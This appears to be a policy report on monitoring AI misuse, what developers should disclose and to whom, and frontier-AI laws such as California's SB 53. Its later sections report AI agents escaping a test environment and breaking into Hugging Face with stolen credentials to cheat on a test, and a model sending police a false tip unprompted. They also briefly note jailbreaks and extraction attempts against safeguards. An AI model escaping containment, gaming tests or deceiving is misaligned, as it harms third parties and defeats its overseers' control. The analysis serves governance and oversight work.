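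Hosting companies can link a payment card or network address to a rented server, which helps an investigator who already has a suspect. An investigator without a suspect cannot infer a crime from heavy computing. Public download counts are even weaker evidence of misuse. Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a month, along with 37 compressed versions and three that people had trained further. Download counts do not measure the number of users, because one company's automated system may download a model many times and a single download can serve thousands of people.

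### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public, and its editors review them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that searches news stories automatically. Both are valuable collections of examples that anyone can use without a developer's permission.

The main bias in incident databases comes from their reliance on the press. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), quotes an expert who complained that incidents are "so dependent on news coverage". A fake video of a president is more likely to make the news than a fraud against a building firm, which the firm may prefer to keep quiet. Misuse is also more likely to be missing if it happens in countries with few reporters or in languages that the compilers don't cover well. The number of recorded incidents may also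 rise only because journalists have become more interested in AI.

Rao and colleagues also cite research showing that each database uses its own criteria, so their totals can't be compared or added together. The term "AI incident" has no settled definition. One database might count the dating-app network as a single incident, while another might count each complaint.

The databases are also not fully independent of developers. If a newspaper writes about one of Anthropic's threat reports, the case can enter a database as a news story. Finding the case in both the database and the threat report would then not count as independent confirmation.

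### Joining three kinds of data

Stein and colleagues argue that governments should connect the evidence that different companies and people hold. They divide it into three kinds:

- integration and model usage: which companies and sectors build on a model, and how much they use it
- application usage: what people do with the resulting products
- incidents and impacts: what harm follows

Hosts usually have the first kind of data, and app makers usually have the second. The third comes mostly from observing the people affected. Stein and colleagues use "interconnected" monitoring to mean both linking these kinds of data and using the results to choose safeguards. They list data points that a government could request, with the drawbacks of each.

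| Data point | Purpose | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users and total volume of use | Measure growth | Coarse; a survey may be enough |
| Use by sector and region | Find heavy reliance on AI | May reveal business opportunities to competitors |
| Intended purpose of requests | See which uses need attention | The same |
| Use of tools such as web browsers | Judge how far AI can act by itself | May reveal trade secrets |
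| Anonymised chats, with consent | Study failures of safeguards | Privacy; people who know they are sharing differ from others |
| Refused requests and closed accounts | Measure misuse and safeguards | May discourage companies from detecting misuse, and inform attackers |
| Incident reports | Prevent repeated failures | Cost, and disputes over what counts |

The proposal draws on other industries. The US Food and Drug Administration combines doctors' observations with population-wide data, and can change a drug's warning label or withdraw it. Stein and colleagues note that incident reporting in hospitals works best when a standard corrective action follows, and that transport accident investigations have sharply reduced deaths, though only in high-income countries. Stein and Dunlop (2024) add in *Safe beyond sale* that Britain's Office for National Statistics receives anonymised card-payment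 data and publishes it for researchers.

These comparisons support the general idea better than its application to misuse. A patient usually knows which drug she took, and a crashed aircraft has a known manufacturer, but the accounts clerk doesn't know whether a model was involved, let alone which one. Card data work well because nearly every card payment passes through a few companies, whereas the use of privately run models passes through none. Totals by sector and region would also be of little use for studying fraudsters, who are a tiny share of users and may give a false location.

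For misuse, linking individual cases would be more useful. Suppose developers together flag 300 AI-assisted fraud campaigns in a month, victims report 200, and 20 appear on both lists. The developers caught 20 of the 200 campaigns that victims reported, or 10%. If that rate holds for all such campaigns, there were about 300 / 0.1 = 3,000.

Ecologists call this method capture–recapture and use it to count animals. Stein and colleagues do not propose it, but it suits the problem because the estimate includes campaigns run on private models, provided victims are as likely to report those as any others. It has serious weaknesses. If developers refer their cases to the police, who then contact the victims, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. If investigators recognise only half the matches, the estimate will double. Someone also has to work out which of the reported frauds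 involved AI.

Such matching would need strict limits. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of people's chats would restrict political freedom. Instead, with victims' consent, an independent body could send the fraudulent emails to developers, who would search their own logs and return only the number of matches.

### What monitoring experts find difficult

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, held three workshops in 2025 with more than 250 participants and reviewed 87 papers. Rao and colleagues sorted the difficulties that came up, several of which bear directly on misuse. Participants did not know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and saw little incentive to report incidents at all. They thought many organisations fail to check for violations of their terms of service, even though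 others can adapt a model to produce child sexual abuse material. They also described open-weight models as harder to monitor and "impossible to retract".

Sharing is technically harder when an AI product runs across several companies' computers, because each company may have only part of the log. Rao and colleagues also quote an earlier finding that developers don't know how people use their model unless the company deploying it monitors use and passes on what it learns.

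The report catalogues what experts said, so it can't show how common or serious each difficulty is. Its literature search ended in June 2025. NIST's *New Report*, a web page summarising the findings, lists poor information sharing and fragmented logs among its highlights but leaves out two of the findings most relevant to misuse, those on open-weight models and terms-of-service violations.

### What to ask of a publisher of open weights

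Z.ai can test a model such as GLM-5.3 before release and observe customers who use it on the company's servers, but it cannot measure how common misuse is among everyone who has downloaded the model. A fair set of disclosures would therefore cover only the testing and the use on its servers.

Before releasing an open-weight model, its publisher should report the dangerous abilities of a version whose refusals testers have removed, because users can remove them too. The publisher should also state how much time and money the removal took, who did the testing, and what result would have stopped the release. This reporting matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer of a closed model can add a classifier a week after release.

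After release, the publisher should report misuse on its own service as any other developer would. It should also list the companies it has authorised to host the model, provide a contact for reporting misuse, and keep a public record of confirmed cases. Hosts that receive requests should publish their own figures, since they can see use that the publisher can't.

Z.ai has done part of this. It discloses on its Hugging Face page that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" and gives the results with detailed test conditions. On one test of writing working attacks, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 tasks within six hours, against 39 for GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company released the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. But the page has no results on biology or refusals and doesn't include what the partners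 found, so readers can't tell why Z.ai considered the model safe to release.

Defenders of open release object that its benefits depend on the lack of oversight. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' data to anyone, and AISI uses such models for safety research that requires access to the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, without asking any company's permission. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, in the Journal of Democracy, argues that activists need these models to resist authoritarian governments. A log of their conversations could put activists in as much danger as any misuse it might reveal.

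Another argument for open models is that they help prevent the concentration of power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers this the clearest case for them, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed an open letter in July urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, and that OpenAI and Google signed later. Anthropic did not sign. Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic competes with those models.

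These arguments are strong against a ban or compulsory monitoring of users, but weak against disclosing tests. The broadcaster would lose nothing if Z.ai published how often GLM-5.3 helps with dangerous biology. Cost is a better objection, because a university laboratory can't pay for the tests that a large company runs. The fullest disclosures could therefore apply only to models that do as well on the relevant tests as a closed model whose developer restricts access because of misuse.

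Some defenders of open models also compare them to open-source software, where outsiders can find flaws and help fix them. The comparison holds for a business that will install the fixes to secure its own copy, but not for misuse, because an attacker can keep using the old version.

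## Which details should be withheld, and who should receive them?

Publishing a flaw helps defenders only if they can repair it before attackers use it. It is uncertain whether defenders could act in time on many of the details developers have about misuse, from a fraudster's web address to the wording that got past a classifier. If developers treated all these details alike, they would either help attackers or leave defenders uninformed.

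### When disclosure helps attackers

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The risk can come from precise data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or from a general idea that a capable person can develop alone. Drawing attention to a method can also create risk, because someone who wants to do harm has many to choose from. A company can help that person by showing which methods its experts fear most, even if every fact it publishes was already public.

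Developers can easily overlook attention hazards when they report misuse, because readers want to hear about the most serious cases. Secrecy can attract attention too. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Swire (2004) argued in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* that either secrecy or disclosure can improve security, depending on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. He was trying to reconcile the military slogan "loose lips sink ships" with the view of many computer experts that there is "no security through obscurity", because outsiders who can inspect a system will help to improve it. The table adds an example from AI misuse to each of his four cases.

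| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain: the news that fraudsters use AI to write emails | Open source: the web address of a fake bank |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military: the exact score at which a classifier flags an account | Information sharing: a weakness that several developers' models have in common |

Swire also observed that secrecy works best against a first attack. It works much less well when attackers can test a defence repeatedly with little effort, as they can with most software and with chatbots. Anthropic reports that one company covertly copying Claude sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting the model's reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. A developer can make such testing harder by banning accounts, but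 it can't expect a weakness to stay hidden just because nobody has published it.

Even for software, full openness can help attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that disclosing flaws in full, rather than in a more limited way, made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and raised the risk of a first attack. These results strongly support waiting until a repair is ready, but they give weaker support to permanent secrecy, because publicity may also push companies to repair their products.

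Software flaws are easier to repair than most other dangers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) notes that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch completely removes the flaw, and that many computers install it automatically. By contrast, some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. When a researcher published a weakness in master-key locks in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the lock systems, building by building. And the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker against nuclear attack.

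Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will help misuse more than it prevents it in a significant fraction of cases, and that this will happen more often than in computer security. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits human habits instead of faulty code. The clerk at the building firm trusted a familiar voice, which is usually sensible. The firm can require staff to ring back on a known number before paying, but every other firm has to make the same change for itself.

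OpenAI borrowed the software approach in 2019, when it delayed releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake text. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University then replicated the model and published their version to show that the delay was futile. In software, a delay gives the maker time to patch the flaw, but OpenAI had no equivalent fix because the weakness was people's trust in what they read.

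### Five questions

Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about research papers, but their argument also applies to threat reports and system cards. Combined with Swire's, it suggests five questions about any detail a developer is thinking of publishing:

- Do attackers already know it, or could they easily find it out?
- Can defenders act on it?
- How soon can they act?
- How reusable is it, by other attackers or against other models?
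- How bad is the worst use of it?

Which details to withhold depends on which attackers the developer has in mind. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use a technique but not to discover it. A developer therefore shouldn't publish a technique just because a foreign intelligence service already uses it, since fraudsters who couldn't have discovered it might copy it. Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, because everyone in the field could use it. They suggest asking what decision one would want the whole field to make.

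The speed of a repair matters because other attackers may find the same weakness independently. Suppose the chance of this is 2% each day. If the repair takes ten days, the chance that someone finds the weakness first is about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰), so keeping quiet is clearly worthwhile. If the repair takes 200 days, the chance is about 98%, so secrecy will probably only delay the discovery, and the people at risk will have had no warning.

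| Detail | Do attackers know it? | Can defenders act? | How soon? | Is it reusable? | Worst use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's domain name | Its owner does | Yes, by blocking it | Minutes | Hardly | The owner learns that someone is watching |
| Unfixed weakness in a safeguard | Perhaps a few | Mainly the developer | Days to months | Yes, until someone repairs it | Whatever the safeguard was meant to prevent |
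| Safeguard's overall failure rate | Roughly, from trial and error | Yes: customers and regulators | Weeks | No, because it contains no method | More people try |
| Detail of pathogen research | A few specialists | Very few | Years, if ever | Yes, indefinitely | Mass death |

A developer should normally publish the domain name at once. It should first check that the domain doesn't belong to a business the attacker has hacked, and it might wait a few days if police are watching the site.

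A developer should repair a weakness in its model before disclosing it. The technique that exploits the weakness may still work on a competitor's model, or on an open-weight model that nobody can update for every user. The developer should test the technique on other models before publishing, and describe the type of weakness without giving the wording of the prompt.

Companies have the least reason to withhold a safeguard's overall failure rate, because it doesn't show attackers how to make the safeguard fail. A breakdown by product or technique could direct them to the weakest point, so a broad range for each of those rates is enough for the public.

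For the pathogen detail, the last two answers outweigh everything else, because a vaccine may take years or never come, and nobody can withdraw the information once it is out. The public can learn that someone sought help making a virus more dangerous without learning which change he had in mind.

### What Anthropic prints and what it holds back

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, for example, lists domains, a network address, app package names and brands for a network of dating apps. Anthropic says it limited the list to infrastructure that the operators controlled and that would be useful to others. It sent the identities of the app-store publishers and the details of how the apps got through review directly to Apple and Google.

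This division is sensible because any security team can block a domain, but only Apple and Google can close a publisher's account or change how their stores review apps. If Anthropic had published the exact tricks, other fraudsters could have copied them before the stores responded. Anthropic does outline the tricks in general terms so readers can see that the operators planned the deception carefully.

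In its account of how Chinese companies copied Claude, Anthropic says it includes "only a small sample" of their techniques. Yet it describes one technique fairly specifically, when it was still introducing defences against it. Moonshot and DeepSeek had both used the technique, but smaller companies may not have known about it. Anthropic may have judged that its new defences would soon make the description useless, but it doesn't say so, and readers can't tell how it chose the sample.

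The rule Anthropic followed in its biology cases is also unclear. The company says it withheld the specific biological agents involved, but it names the chikungunya virus, bird flu and the family of viruses that includes smallpox. If it meant that it withheld strains and laboratory techniques, it should have said so. These viruses are well known, so naming them gives nobody a method, and it helps readers judge how serious the cases are. However, Anthropic also explains why one of them might appeal to an attacker, which is a clear attention hazard. It would have been better to give that explanation to governments instead.

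Anthropic reports that Z.ai's employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model because they thought the safeguards were weaker, but it doesn't name the other company. Naming Opus 4.6 helped readers who want to know how well older models' safeguards work. Withholding the competitor's name gave that company time to respond, provided that Anthropic told it about the finding.

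### The PHP leak

Security researchers' standard way of handling a flaw before a fix exists is called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the software's maker in private, the maker prepares a patch, and everyone involved observes an embargo, an agreement to keep quiet until a set date. In October 2026 an embargo failed on two critical flaws in PHP, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. PHP runs some 70% of websites, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026).

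| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A security audit turns up one of the flaws, but nobody knows how to exploit it, and work on a repair repeatedly stalls |
| 27 August 2026 | PHP's security team opens a private advisory after outside researchers report the flaw |
| 25 September | Programmers propose a repair |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack |
| 20 October | News of the flaws leaks |
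| 21 October | PHP releases the patches, a day earlier than planned |

*What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) recounts how the embargo broke in several places on the same day. Someone posted anonymously on a forum, and screenshots spread before the post was taken down. The security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. According to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, the forum user didn't know about the restrictions.

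At least one company also had a reason to ship fixes early. *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* (Gooding, 2026) reports the PHP Foundation's complaint that Chainguard, a software supplier, released fixes before the embargo ended. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that reports of attacks justified the early release. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (ericlbarnes, 2026) argues that those reports don't hold up. Amazon's observation gives some support to the claim that attacks had begun, but it doesn't show that one recipient should have decided for everyone when to release the fixes. Anyone who compares the patched code with the old code can learn a good deal about the flaw.

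For about a day, website operators had rumours and no official advice. Daubois found that the rumours were right about the severity but wrong about most of the details. The most repeated advice was to turn off a setting that concerned only one of the two flaws. None of the articles Daubois read mentioned the stopgap that PHP's own advisory listed first for the other flaw. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that even after the release, operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP at all and where to get the patch.

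PHP still had good reason not to publish everything in August. The repair changed 390 files and took weeks. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that mass attacks began shortly after the patches came out, which suggests that announcing the flaw without a patch would have been dangerous. Whittaker judges that the wave of hacks was largely averted. The leak did limited damage mainly because the patch was nearly ready when it happened.

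The two years before the embargo were a worse failure. The PHP Foundation explained that its security team worked by consensus and "feared the repercussions of shipping the wrong choice" (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). The foundation called the delay "a structural failure" (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*). Because the flaw was secret, few outsiders could ask why nobody had fixed it.

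An AI developer can apply the lessons of this case by writing the public warning on the day it learns of a weakness, so that accurate advice is ready if the news leaks. It can mark every copy with the restrictions and the release date, since a recipient may pass it to somebody who never agreed to them. It can also agree in advance that evidence of attacks will end the embargo early, and name who will make that decision.

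The developer of a closed model needs to tell far fewer people before publication than PHP did, because it runs the model itself and any improvement to a classifier takes effect for every customer immediately. This advantage disappears if the same weakness affects several companies' models, because each company has to make its own repair and publication isn't safe until the last one has finished.

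### Four audiences

A developer can share a detail with selected recipients instead of publishing it or withholding it from everyone. Two papers discuss who should receive which information, although neither is about records of misuse.

In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) considers eight kinds of information that a developer has before it trains a frontier model, and weighs the benefit to society of sharing each against the danger of helping attackers or revealing commercial secrets. For example, the developer could tell the public whether it considers its protection against theft sufficient, and tell its home government exactly what that protection is. Belfield is less convinced that the location of the computers should be secret, since the largest sites are increasingly obvious and satellite images can show their power supply.

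Belfield also notes that some disclosures can be checked against each other. The length of training, the computing power, the size of the dataset and the model's expected ability should be roughly consistent, and a mismatch would raise questions. A government could also compare a developer's claimed detection rate with the number of abusive accounts it missed until other companies reported them. For most of the eight items, though, Belfield says only that someone must weigh the costs and benefits, so companies still have to decide what to disclose.

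*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* is more definite. It covers models that a company uses for its own important work, where misuse would come from employees or intruders.

| Information | Benefit of disclosure | Risk | Proposed solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| How an internal model is related to released ones | Outsiders can infer what safety training it had | Reveals research plans | Auditors and regulators first, the public after a short delay |
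| Share of computing power that internal models use | Shows how fast AI is taking over research | Competitors may speed up | A rough public summary, with exact figures under a confidentiality agreement or for regulators |
| Tasks and degree of autonomy | Shows how serious an incident could be | Reveals working methods and attracts criticism | A public summary, with details for trusted outsiders |
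| Safeguards and attempts to defeat them | Assures outsiders that the protection is adequate | Helps attackers evade it | The same |

There is good evidence that giving sensitive details to a few trusted testers can improve safeguards. According to the paper, Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their classifiers. The testers found several weaknesses, including jailbreaks that worked on many kinds of request, and the companies used these findings to strengthen their safeguards. Publishing the classifiers would have let attackers look for the same weaknesses.

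The next table applies this approach to evidence of misuse.

| Information | Public | Vetted researchers | Other developers | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domains and network addresses | Yes, promptly | As for the public | The same day | The same day |
| Unfixed weakness | Only that serious ones exist | Those testing the repair | Those whose models may share it | The national AI security institute |
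| Failure rates | Overall rate, and ranges by product | Exact rates and test methods | Test methods, to make results comparable | Exact rates |
| Pathogen details | The general kind of research | A few biosecurity specialists | Enough to test their own classifiers | The agency responsible for biosecurity |
| Users' identities | No | No | Only traces needed to stop continuing abuse | Only in a justified referral |

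Vetted researchers need permission to publish their conclusions, including those that embarrass the developer, even when they can't publish the details. Otherwise the developer gets free testing and the public learns nothing. Researchers should be vetted on their skills and security precautions, preferably by someone other than the developer.

Other developers are often the most useful recipients, because someone banned by one company can move to another within minutes. But developers are also competitors, and Belfield notes that passing commercial secrets privately between competitors might raise problems under competition law, whereas giving them to the public or a government should not. Companies can reduce this risk by sharing only what is necessary, such as a fraudster's network address but not prices or launch dates, or by going through a third party or a government.

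The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is one such third party. In 2025 its member companies agreed to share information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous abilities. With a standing agreement, companies don't have to negotiate terms during an incident. But a small developer or a company that hosts open-weight models may have the same weakness as the members, so the forum should be able to warn non-members too.

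Governments can do things that companies can't, such as arrest someone or secure a laboratory. They can also misuse what they receive. An intelligence agency might rather exploit a weakness in a foreign company's safeguards than see it repaired, and Anthropic's report describes officials who used Claude against their critics. A developer should therefore report a weakness to a body whose job is defence, on the written condition that the information be used only for repair and testing. A government could ignore that condition, so the developer should send only as much detail as the task requires.

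### Secrecy that hides failure

The obvious objection is that a company can withhold anything it would prefer not to discuss by calling it dangerous. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* distinguishes between keeping secrets from attackers and keeping them from competitors. Avoiding embarrassment is a third possible motive. The law allows some redactions, as the next section explains, but a company can comply with it and still withhold too much.

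Four rules would make this harder. The developer should mark every redaction, give the reason, name the organisations that have seen the full text, and set a date for reviewing the decision. An invented developer might add this table to its report:

| What the developer removed | Reason | Who has the full text | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a page on a weakness in the fraud classifier | Security: not yet repaired | The UK's AI Security Institute and two other developers | On repair, or by 1 March 2027 |
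| The name of a laboratory technique | Security: could help someone make a weapon | The home government's biosecurity agency | 1 December 2027 |
| The number of business customers | Commercial | The company's auditor | Next report |

Marking each omission lets readers see how much is missing and distinguish a report with three short redactions from one that leaves out a whole category of misuse. Developers should also say whether they are protecting security, commercial interests, a user's privacy or a police investigation, because "sensitive information" could mean any of these or merely that the details are embarrassing.

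The most useful rule is probably that developers should name who receives the full text, because readers then know who could contradict the developer. Each recipient should be free to say whether it thinks the redactions are justified, without revealing what was removed. If nobody outside the company has seen the full text, the developer should say so, and readers can give its claims less weight.

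The review date is meant to keep details from staying secret longer than necessary. Shevlane and Dafoe cite an example in which software flaws are often published after only about a month. For a weakness in a safeguard, 90 days would be a reasonable limit. The developer would then either publish a general description or explain why it needs more time. Details about a pathogen may have to stay secret indefinitely, but someone should still check each year that the reason for withholding them holds.

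Marking a redaction may show an attacker where to look. The developer can limit this risk by using the same few phrases for every redaction and by not saying which product a weakness affects. If marking the redaction would still expose an investigation, the developer could leave it unmarked and disclose the redaction in the next report.

Developers could give the list of the most sensitive items to a trusted outsider instead of publishing it. If the PHP team had sent such an outsider one sentence in 2024, saying that it knew of a flaw, had not agreed on a fix and would review the matter in 90 days, the outsider would have had a reason to ask about it that year.

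## What must developers disclose by law?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have laws on frontier AI. These laws require developers to publish a good deal about what their models could do and how they guard against disaster, but almost nothing about the misuse they have found.

### What SB 53 makes public

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It is much narrower than an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and an analysis for the California State Assembly called its approach "very light-touch".

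California's SB 53 applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Most of the duties apply only to large developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe how the company:

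- sets the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous
- chooses safeguards and reviews them before release
- uses outside assessors
- protects unreleased models from theft
- responds to critical safety incidents
- handles risks from its own use of its models

The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but because the company writes the framework, it can reduce the risk of a fine by keeping its promises vague.

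Developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers have to provide little more than basic product information, including the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. Developers can meet these requirements with a system card that contains this information.

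Anthropic's September card goes far beyond these requirements. SB 53 sets no minimum length for the summaries and doesn't require test scores or a failure rate for safeguards. Developers also don't have to publish how many accounts they banned, how common misuse is, or what their investigators found after release.

Large developers also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The public does not see these summaries.

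Developers may redact published documents only to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full text for five years. They don't have to set a date for reviewing the redaction or name anyone who has seen the full text.

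SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Hiding evidence of weapons work could break this rule, but understating ordinary fraud probably would not, because of how the law defines catastrophic risk.

### What counts as a catastrophe

A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a disaster of a certain size. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The model must also do one of three things:

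- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- escape the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

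The condition about human oversight excludes a lot of misuse, however large the damage. A criminal might cause $2 billion in losses by having a model write malware, then picking the targets and launching the attack himself. The model would have helped a great deal, but it would not have carried out the attack without human oversight. SB 53 therefore covers misuse mainly when someone uses a model to build a weapon of mass destruction or leaves the model to commit the crime by itself.

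The definition of a critical safety incident, the kind of event that developers must report, has four limbs.

| Limb | What has to happen | Misuse that could qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or tampering | Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury | A thief uses a stolen model in an attack that injures someone |
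| Catastrophe | A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | A terrorist kills more than 50 people with a weapon that a model helped him make |
| Loss of control | Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury | Normally none |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Normally none |

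The fourth limb does not apply to tests designed to provoke such deception.

The second part can be read in two ways. The natural reading is that the harm itself must be as large as the definition requires. But a lawyer could argue that a smaller harm also counts if it came from the same danger, for example if a weapon capable of killing thousands killed three people.

The first part of this definition is narrower than the matching part in SB 53's whistleblower rules, which protect employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and who report dangers. Under those rules, the theft of a model also counts if it damages property. A theft that led to large financial losses but no injuries would therefore be a critical safety incident under the whistleblower rules, but the company would not have to report it on that ground.

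### Deadlines, secrecy and fines

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The shorter deadline applies only to events that meet the definition of a critical safety incident, so it would not have required OpenAI to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account in June 2025.

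Both deadlines run from discovery, so a developer that detects misuse late still meets them if it then reports promptly. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model, acting without instructions, sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic did not notice until late September and told the department in early October. Misuse can take at least as long to find, because the person responsible is usually trying to hide it.

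The report can be short. On the state's form, developers give the date, a plain description of the event, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents confidentially through the online portal described in the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

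California's public records law does not apply to the reports, so a journalist cannot obtain them through a records request. The state may pass them to legislators, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor a yearly anonymised and aggregated summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

The first summary may contain very little because few events qualify. A count of zero would mean only that the office had reviewed no event that met the definition, but a reader could conclude that nobody seriously misused a frontier model in 2026. The office could prevent this misunderstanding by printing, beside the count, the definition and the number of reports it received about events below the threshold.

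A large developer that fails to report an incident or publish a required document can be fined up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue. Only the attorney general can sue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but these fines do not apply to them.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-known event to fall below California's threshold was an attack by AI agents, not misuse by a person. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The agents were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat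 on the test (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported in September that California said the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold. That conclusion is easy to understand for three parts of the definition. Public accounts mention no deaths or injuries, which rules out the first and third parts, and no damage near $1 billion, which rules out the second on its natural reading. The decision also counts against the looser reading of the second part, since an autonomous cyberattack did take place.

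The fourth limb comes closest to applying. The agents got past controls that OpenAI had set, and the exception for tests covers only tests meant to provoke deception. But it also requires that the agents deceived OpenAI and that their conduct showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, and people can disagree about both.

If a person had used a model for the same break-in, the incident would have been even further from meeting the threshold. The third and fourth limbs concern a model's own conduct, and the second excludes cyberattacks with human oversight, which a hacker directing the attack would have provided.

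Once California knew about the break-in, it could act without SB 53. On 16 November the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered and misled the public. The suit includes a public nuisance claim, and *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) reports that it also relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

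But OpenAI had itself announced the break-in. Bonta also says the company failed to provide detailed information on dozens of other incidents. If a developer does not disclose an incident that falls below the threshold, general laws against unfair business practices are of little use, because the state does not know there is anything to investigate.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

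New York's governor negotiated amendments to the RAISE Act as a condition of signing it, and the act now closely follows SB 53. The biggest differences are a shorter deadline, higher fines for repeat violations, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Illinois has also adopted a framework inspired by SB 53, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

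The EU AI Act requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary Code of Practice gives companies one way to show that they comply, and its Safety and Security chapter fills in details such as deadlines. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, while Meta refused.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
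|---|---|---|---|
| In force in early December 2026? | Yes, since January 2026 | No, from 1 January 2027 | Yes, since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Main target | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million | Large developers, defined much as in California | Models with systemic risk, which the act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
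| Published documents | Safety framework and transparency reports | Much the same | Under the code, summaries of the framework and model reports where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | The state | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
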